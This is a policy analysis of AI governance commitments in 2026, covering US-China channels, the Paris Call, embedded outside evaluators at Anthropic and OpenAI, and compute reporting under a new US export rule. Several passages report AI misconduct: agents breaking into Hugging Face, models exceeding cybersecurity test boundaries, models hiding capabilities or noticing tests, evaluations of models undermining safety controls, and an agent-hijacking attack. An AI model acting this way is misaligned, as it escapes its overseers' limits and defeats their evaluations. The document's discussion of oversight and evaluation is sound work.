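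The main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting was an oral understanding. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside a more general one from Xinhua. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

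Xi's remark is compatible with the understanding Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. A Chinese official could later say that Xi had stated a principle and promised nothing about military operations. The understanding also includes no way to check compliance. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought.

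It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the round. But news accounts of the meeting describe no separate session, exchange of testing methods or decision about who will operate the channel. The meeting did produce the military understanding, but Bessent had led his audience to expect a different result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

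### How a channel can coexist with rejecting global regulation

The American government made these agreements while broadly opposing international control of AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Three days later, his summit with Xi ended in agreement on the channel. VOA's report on Shenzhen quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and also quotes his remark at the Asia-Pacific summit there that "we have to watch it".

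These positions are consistent if the objection is to outside supervision. The channel has only two participants and no secretariat. It creates no rules for developers, and each government decides what to send. If China alerted the United States to the hospital break-in, American officials would receive useful information without giving anyone outside their government a say over American AI. China can also still support a central role for the UN, since the channel isn't meant to be the only forum.

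The American and Chinese positions would be harder to reconcile if Trump objected to all restraint. *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. In Washington, Xi instead called for AI development to stay "always under human control". Trump said afterwards that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was ahead, Al Bayan reports. An administration that suspects this motive will probably resist going beyond warnings of incidents to limits on what causes them.

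The channel could still grow. Once the two governments agree on a threshold, they will have a shared standard for what counts as serious. Officials may then start asking why a particular alert came late, and an informal practice might begin to resemble a duty. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. If so, a narrow channel is more likely to survive than one that becomes a general reporting system for AI development.

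### The Paris Call

The Élysée, the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, and the list includes no Chinese company.

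The wording is stronger for developers than for governments. Developers "commit to disclose" what their models can do and any known risks. They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, even during training or internal use. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signatories also recognize the value of improving existing incident reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

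The promise most relevant to verification has the most qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and also "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Nobody has the job of deciding what is appropriate. Suppose OpenAI let an evaluator test one model and refused access to the next. It could reply that the second model posed less risk, or that its existing contracts did not provide for the test. An evaluator could report the refusal as a fact but could not easily call it a breach. This wording lets a developer accept evaluators without conceding that any of them has a right to enter. (Contracts between developers and evaluators can be much more specific.)

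The signatories went further on national regulators, promising "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. The companies may have conceded less than it appears, because "competent" leaves open which country's authorities they mean. A British official might think it includes British authorities whenever an American company offers a model in Britain, while the company might think it means only American ones. The four powers in Berlin used "the competent German authorities" in much the same way. The ambiguity will cause no trouble until two authorities give a developer conflicting instructions.

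Companies signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, which also affects its authority. Treaties are normally agreements between states or international organisations, and in 1952 the International Court of Justice held that a contract between Iran and a British oil company was not a treaty between Iran and Britain. The mixed list of signatories therefore makes the Paris Call look more like a political declaration, although its wording matters more than the list. Signing also let three of the most important American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, make promises to France and other foreign governments that the US government had not made.

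A safety group complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The call sets no deadlines, no common limits on risk, and no penalty for a company that does nothing. The complaint is fair about outside evaluation, where a developer could do very little and still claim to have met its commitment.

The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Anyone could then see which companies had published results. The publisher still decides what is sensitive, so a company could omit its worst results, but publishing nothing would be hard to explain. The best defence of the Paris Call is probably that it gives national authorities and the public results to compare, and that stricter terms might have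 driven away the American companies. That defence depends on the repository being created.

### The call for an international institution

Seven weeks earlier, on September 21, a different group of governments had asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), launched by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The Finnish list has leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, though the call is often described as a statement by 21 countries, as in Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Other leaders could still add their names, and press counts vary between 20 and 22.

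The signatories call on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access". They leave unclear whether the law or the companies themselves should make the testing mandatory. Five of the governments that endorsed this language (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) accepted the phrase "where appropriate" in Paris, most likely because they were making a request of companies in September but needed the companies to sign in November.

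The larger request is for UN members to consider setting up an international institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together when a model passes a certain level of capability. This is more cautious than proposing an inspectorate. "Enable verification" could mean inspecting developers or lending governments specialists and test equipment.

Even the cautious version would require states to make the concession that the US-China arrangements and the Paris Call avoid. An institution that sets standards would decide what counts as safe enough. If it could convene states because a model had crossed a threshold, a company's work in California or Hangzhou would become a proper subject for an international meeting. Someone would also have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and would need evidence from the developer. A savings clause could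 protect each state's position on who regulates AI, but the institution's purpose would still clearly be to oversee AI.

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that Stubb would prefer a similar body within the UN, but left its form open so that objections to the UN would not block the proposal. He wants the United States and China to join eventually and argues that some safeguards would serve both. Leaving the form open may help persuade a government that dislikes the UN in particular, but it does much less to persuade one that rejects global governance of AI altogether.

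Many of the signatories would also give up less by making this concession than the United States or China would. Eight of the twenty countries belong to the European Union, where the AI Act already lets the European Commission supervise general-purpose models. Few of the others have developers at the frontier. They would gain information about models built elsewhere and open few of their own to inspection. This does not make the proposal wrong, since people in those countries bear the risks too. But support from twenty governments is weak evidence that the United States and China, whose participation matters most, will agree.

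### What each commitment concedes

None of the published texts contains an express savings clause. The omission matters least in the Paris Call, because its qualifications already leave developers free to refuse an evaluator. It matters more for the incident channel, which officials might use repeatedly for years. If the two governments write a memorandum on the channel, they could add a sentence such as "Sending, answering or withholding an alert does not accept responsibility for an incident or anyone's authority to demand an alert." For now, both governments protect their positions by making separate announcements and promising very little.

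| Commitment | Duty | Verifier | Legal form | Authority conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits; Bessent also expected an exchange of testing practices | None | Separate government announcements | None |
| US-China incident channel | Set up a channel; no public threshold for sending an alert | None, though a recipient may have its own records | Separate government announcements | None so far; a fixed duty to send alerts would concede something |
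| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Keep humans involved in major military decisions, on Bessent's account | None | Oral | None |
| Paris Call | Disclose known risks, publish non-sensitive findings and support outside evaluation where appropriate | National authorities and independent evaluators | Political declaration by governments and companies | Companies accept oversight by "competent" national authorities, without agreeing which ones |
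| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Test models before release, share incident reports and explore an international institution | Independent evaluators, perhaps with help from the institution | Political appeal, open to more signatories | Signatories accept in principle that an international institution could set standards and enable verification |

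## How do developers open their models to outside evaluators in stages?

No state can yet inspect another's AI developers, but outside evaluators already work inside two leading American companies with the companies' permission. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began receiving "employee-like access" in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will work inside OpenAI. Both companies link these programmes to the White House accord, in which they agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators.

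### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The least intrusive approach is to question the model through the public interface, as any customer could, so the company reveals nothing extra. But if the model refuses to answer, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the capability or has safeguards that hide it. The company can also usually read the evaluator's questions and might train its next model on them.

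Evaluators can get the same kind of answer through a pre-release interface, while the developer still has time to act on it. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. For o3, it gave evaluators early checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model) and launch candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators with this access learn what the company is about to release and roughly when, which competitors and investors would like to know.

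Safeguards block some of the information a model can provide, so evaluators need a version without them to test the full range of its knowledge. Anyone who stole that version could get help that the public product would refuse to give, so it needs much better protection. Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests, which sometimes use deliberately lowered safeguards.

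Reasoning records, also called chains of thought, are the notes a model writes while it works out an answer. They can show that the model noticed it was being tested, or that it knew an answer and withheld it, although models don't always write this down. A competitor could train its own model to imitate the records. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

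Evaluators can also use records of what models do inside the company to check whether a model has already misbehaved during real work. These records also reveal what the company is researching, and there can be far too many to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

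Training records and staff can help evaluators understand why a model behaves as it does. The records might show that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and an employee might mention a worrying test that the company dropped. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an Anthropic risk report and draws on five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. This level of access exposes training methods, which may be a developer's most valuable secrets, and it can get employees into trouble.

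Evaluators who stay inside the company can check whether it keeps its promises between reports. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow decisions about building and deploying them. They also learn the company's plans and hear its internal arguments.

Developers don't have to grant these levels of access in order. A developer might allow staff interviews but never hand over a model without safeguards. The risk also depends on who the evaluator is. A company that would show its training methods to a nonprofit in California could refuse outright to show them to a Chinese ministry.

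### METR at Anthropic

The six-person METR team has Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR is there with Anthropic's permission.

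CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers of evaluator access. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions, which they may criticise. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

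This is staged access in practice, but only Anthropic decides when an evaluator gets more access. In an agreement between governments, that would let one side control the whole schedule. A better trigger would be an event both sides can observe, such as a completed review with no leak.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI gives each assessor a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study how models work internally during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

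ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor receives only what OpenAI thinks its task needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

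OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access. The public could therefore read a reassuring report on released models while the committee reads worse findings about an internal one.

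Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer says the company switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

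### Testing by government institutes

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released version. At first it thought attackers couldn't use them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

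OpenAI gave the British institute deeper access, including versions of models with some protections lifted, internal policies, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The institute met OpenAI weekly and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. This arrangement may be the most useful precedent for an international agreement, because a foreign government's evaluators tested American models without Britain claiming a right to do so. But Britain is a close ally of the United States and has no developer comparable to OpenAI.

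| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors | US and UK institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined task for each assessor | Mainly dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request | Public reports leave out details that could help attackers |
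| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Assessors write their own reports, with limits on staff statements and internal-only models | Some joint reports by the institutes; OpenAI also reports findings "where possible and relevant" |
| Ending access | No law requires Anthropic to continue | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; OpenAI decides on any extension | The developer can withhold its next model |

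### Do developers control their own examiners?

OpenAI's critics say it controls its outside evaluators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

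This last rule does the most damage because an employee with bad news is unlikely to want the company present. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. All three researchers say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

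Money is a smaller problem, though not a trivial one. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is much too large to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

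OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. More fundamentally, nobody was forcing the company to admit assessors, and it might have refused them if the only alternative was to give them employee-like access.

That reply justifies accepting the pilots, but not treating them as a general inspection. A foreign government should give much more weight to a problem these assessors report than to their finding none. If an assessor finds that a monitor misses deception, the problem is real regardless of who chose the assessor. But OpenAI chose where the assessors look, so they could miss problems elsewhere. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

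Developers also seem to change their access terms under pressure. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The right to describe refusals in public may be the most important term evaluators have won, because it exposes an unreasonable refusal to public criticism even when nobody can overrule it.

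### What changes when testing becomes compulsory

When OpenAI lets CAISI test a model, neither side concedes anything about whether the government could have demanded the test. The White House accord also leaves that question open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its examiner and negotiate the terms, including protection against waiving its legal rights.

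A compulsory test removes most of that bargaining power. The examiner's access is set by statute, and a developer that refuses can be fined or blocked from releasing its model. Developers would argue about scope in court instead of in a contract negotiation. In the United States, the Constitution generally entitles a business to raise objections before a neutral decision-maker before it must submit to a warrantless inspection, except in closely regulated industries. A law on AI testing would probably lead to a dispute about whether AI had become such an industry.

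The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. It would forbid developers to release a model without taking part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand code, training data and model weights, so developers, who now choose what to show, would have to hand over almost everything. Such a law would settle who can examine developers in the United States, but it would give China no right to the results.

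California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but does not require them to give outside evaluators access to their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the document that California requires and as the public summary expected under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI can satisfy both authorities with the same text without taking a position on how far either one's power extends.

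The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. If the European Commission can't get enough information by asking, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows these fines from August 2026.

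The code of practice explains how a developer can show that it complies with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list. The safety and security chapter generally requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to obey the Act but give up a convenient way to show that they do.

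China's powers are also compulsory, but their purpose is partly different. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers, when inspected, to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it, and how their algorithms work. Providers must also give inspectors technical help, and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. A 2024 technical standard asks providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and to accept the data only if at least 96% pass. Much of this checking looks for politically forbidden content, so a regulator could know a model's training data in detail and still know very little about whether the model could help someone work with a pathogen.

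The rules apply only to public services, so they could miss a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Such models may worry other governments most.

### When the evaluator is a foreigner

In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models. Such a suspension is a greater risk to a foreign evaluator than a developer changing its mind, because neither a good contract nor a willing developer can restore access.

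American export law treats showing controlled technology to most foreign nationals as an export to their country, even if it happens inside the United States. Apollo Research and Faculty, the Accenture business that works with Anthropic, both began in London. If the United States restricted models by nationality, each might have to check every team member's citizenship and replace some people during a test. The British institute could lose all access, and a Chinese institute would be unlikely to get any.

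Governments have a legitimate reason for such restrictions, since an evaluator might pass on what it learns or copy a model. But a government could also suspend access just as an evaluator was about to report an embarrassing result. An agreement can't prevent this, but it can distinguish a legal suspension from a developer's refusal. The finding would then record that the government ended the test and how much the evaluator had completed.

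The safest solution is for each country's evaluators to test their own country's models using questions from the other country. Foreign specialists would receive the scores and might later watch a session, but they wouldn't operate the model. This would give them weaker evidence, but the exchange would also suffer less if a country introduced a new restriction on foreigners.

### A three-stage schedule

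Suppose the United States and China agree to exchange findings about whether new models could help someone make a pathogen. CAISI tests American models and a Chinese institute tests Chinese ones. Each asks 100 questions, half of them written by the other. The numbers and terms in this example are illustrative.

1. **Before release.** A developer gives its own country's institute 40 days' notice before releasing a model above an agreed size. The institute then has 10 days to ask the questions through a pre-release interface.
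2. **Without safeguards.** If the model refuses more than 20 questions, the institute gets 10 more days with a version without safeguards, on the developer's own machines.
3. **Records and staff.** If that version scores at least 10 points below the developer's previous model, it may be hiding what it knows. The institute then gets five days to read reasoning records and interview two of the people who ran the developer's own tests.

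Extra access ends when the institute has its answer or the time runs out, and access to the next model starts again at the first stage. After two exchanges without a leak, the other country's specialists may watch the second stage, but a leak suspends that privilege for a year.

Suppose an American model refuses 70 of the questions, so CAISI moves to the second stage and tests it without safeguards. The model answers 60 correctly. The company's previous model answered 75 correctly, and because of the 15-point drop, CAISI moves to the third stage and asks for the reasoning behind the 40 wrong answers. The company refuses to hand over copies of the reasoning because a competitor could train on them.

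The company has three days to suggest another way to answer the question. It offers to let two CAISI specialists read the records on a company computer and take notes. The specialists find that in six cases the model wrote down the right answer and then gave a wrong one. The finding sent to Beijing includes that number, but neither the records nor the answers about pathogens. The process has taken at most 28 days, which leaves the company 12 days to fix the problem or postpone the release.

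If the company had offered nothing, CAISI would have reported that it asked for the records, that the company refused, citing trade secrets, and that the question remained unanswered. Beijing could then have withheld its next summary until it got an answer, without either government calling the refusal a breach.

This schedule depends heavily on each institute being honest about its own country's companies. After the release, Beijing could check part of an American finding by having someone put its 50 questions to the public version. If the model readily answered questions it had supposedly refused, that would raise doubts about the finding, or about whether CAISI had tested the released model.

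## How can computing power be reported without accepting another state's jurisdiction?

The three-stage schedule starts when a developer gives notice of a model above an agreed size. Agreements usually measure size by the computing used in training, so each government would want to know where the other's AI chips are and how much work they do. Either could send a chip count without conceding anything about authority. Sending one becomes harder once the other government has demanded similar information under its own law, as the United States did in November 2026.

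### What governments and companies can report

Different companies keep records of an AI chip at different points in its life, and each record has its own gap.

| What a party reports | Who has the record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Foundries, which make the circuits, and packaging companies, which join them to memory | Where the chips go |
| Chips sold | Chip designers such as Nvidia, and server makers | Resale, and chips the buyer sends elsewhere |
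| Chips installed | Data centre operators | Who uses them |
| Chips moved | Owners, shippers and customs offices | Smuggled chips |
| Computing done | Operators, who bill by the hour, and developers | What the work was for |

The number of chips sold to a country can differ widely from the number installed there. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. A registry based on sales would have credited Singapore with many chips it didn't have.

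The parties also have to decide whether to count chips by where they are or by who uses them. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, the chips are Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. Before the new American rule, forecasters expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Even an accurate declaration of every chip on Chinese territory would have left out this rented computing.

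### Capacity and work done

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip could work, so a stock of chips has a TPP even when it is switched off. Training thresholds, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, refer to the number of operations that chips have carried out.

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. The American rule sets its threshold at 12 million TPP, which takes 758 H100s to reach, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses a slightly more exact rating of 15,832 and gets the same chip count. With one of Nvidia's newer systems, it takes four racks to reach the threshold.

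Working out FLOP also requires a running time and a utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. At 40% utilisation:

- 757 chips × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second
- 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ÷ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

In a year, a site just under the American threshold could therefore perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly enough to reach the EU threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that rate, 757 chips could train it in about five months. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

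The site could also train faster without adding chips. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and developers can use 8-bit numbers for much of a training run. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the bit length, so it stays the same when the speed doubles and the bit length halves. At the same utilisation, the site would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 19 days.

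TPP is easier to check because an inspector can count chips, while FLOP is closer to what governments worry about but depends more on what the developer reports. Chip-hours are a useful compromise. If a customer used 757 chips for 39 days, the operator's bills would show about 709,000 chip-hours. The customer could halve its declared FLOP by claiming 20% utilisation instead of 40%, but the bill would stay the same.

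*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures. It rates billing records as usable now, although they don't cover machines that developers own and run themselves. Chips that reliably count their own operations would take another 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to come into wide use. For the next few years, governments could sensibly exchange counts of chips and chip-hours, and treat FLOP figures as developers' estimates.

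### The American rule on foreign data centres

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access to AI chips on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although BIS is still accepting comments. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but many had been renting them in other countries.

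A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the supplier reports it. It does not cover data centres in the United States, where a Chinese company can still rent the same chips.

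The rule also covers chips that left the supplier long ago. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and rents them to local banks, but next spring starts renting 800 of them to a Chinese developer instead. No chip crosses a border or changes owner, but BIS treats the new use as a "transfer" within Malaysia that needs an American licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that did not help import the chips. Operators that already provide "significant" computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

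Operators also have to know their customers, which the law professor Liu Han-Wei called "a condition of access to the hardware" in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*. BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The checks extend past the immediate customer to cases such as a Singaporean start-up training a model for a Chinese company.

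Lawyers already describe the threshold differently. WilmerHale adds up the computing power that all covered companies receive at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the amount a single company receives. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s at one site, the site would be over the threshold by WilmerHale's description but well under it by Katten's. An international agreement that used the 12 million TPP figure would need to specify whether it applies to all covered companies at a site combined or to each one separately.

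BIS also requires a licence to supply the chips themselves to five countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), whoever will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The economist Ramkishen Rajan said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* that two companies in the same Singapore building could face quite different rules.

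### Why compliance may look like consent

A Malaysian operator that applies for this licence is asking the US government for permission to rent machines it owns in Malaysia to a Chinese client. BIS reasons that its authority over an American chip continues after the sale. But The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not an export. BIS also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports the whole rule. An American court could later decide that BIS never had this power, after foreign operators had spent months accepting it.

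Suppliers must tell recipients that any later switch to a restricted use will need BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that takes delivery without comment has therefore received BIS's claim to jurisdiction in writing, and will find it hard to deny knowing about it.

Disclosing a past violation would concede even more. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already covered chips bought for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it tells companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. An operator that did so would be admitting that American law governed its rentals, even though it had good reason at the time to think otherwise.

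None of this automatically binds Malaysia. Acquiescence depends on what a state does or fails to do, so a minister's words matter more than a company's form. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Wong was more careful, saying that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it would act against companies that use Singapore to evade them and could "facilitate" American checks there. American officials may see the same chips in both countries, but Wong's wording presents each check as Singapore's choice.

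That choice is under some pressure, because the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). When a government in Singapore's position helps with a check, it could say, "We assist at our own discretion and take no position on whether foreign law applies here." An operator could put something similar in its licence application. BIS might ignore the statement, but the Preah Vihear judgment suggests that saying nothing would be worse.

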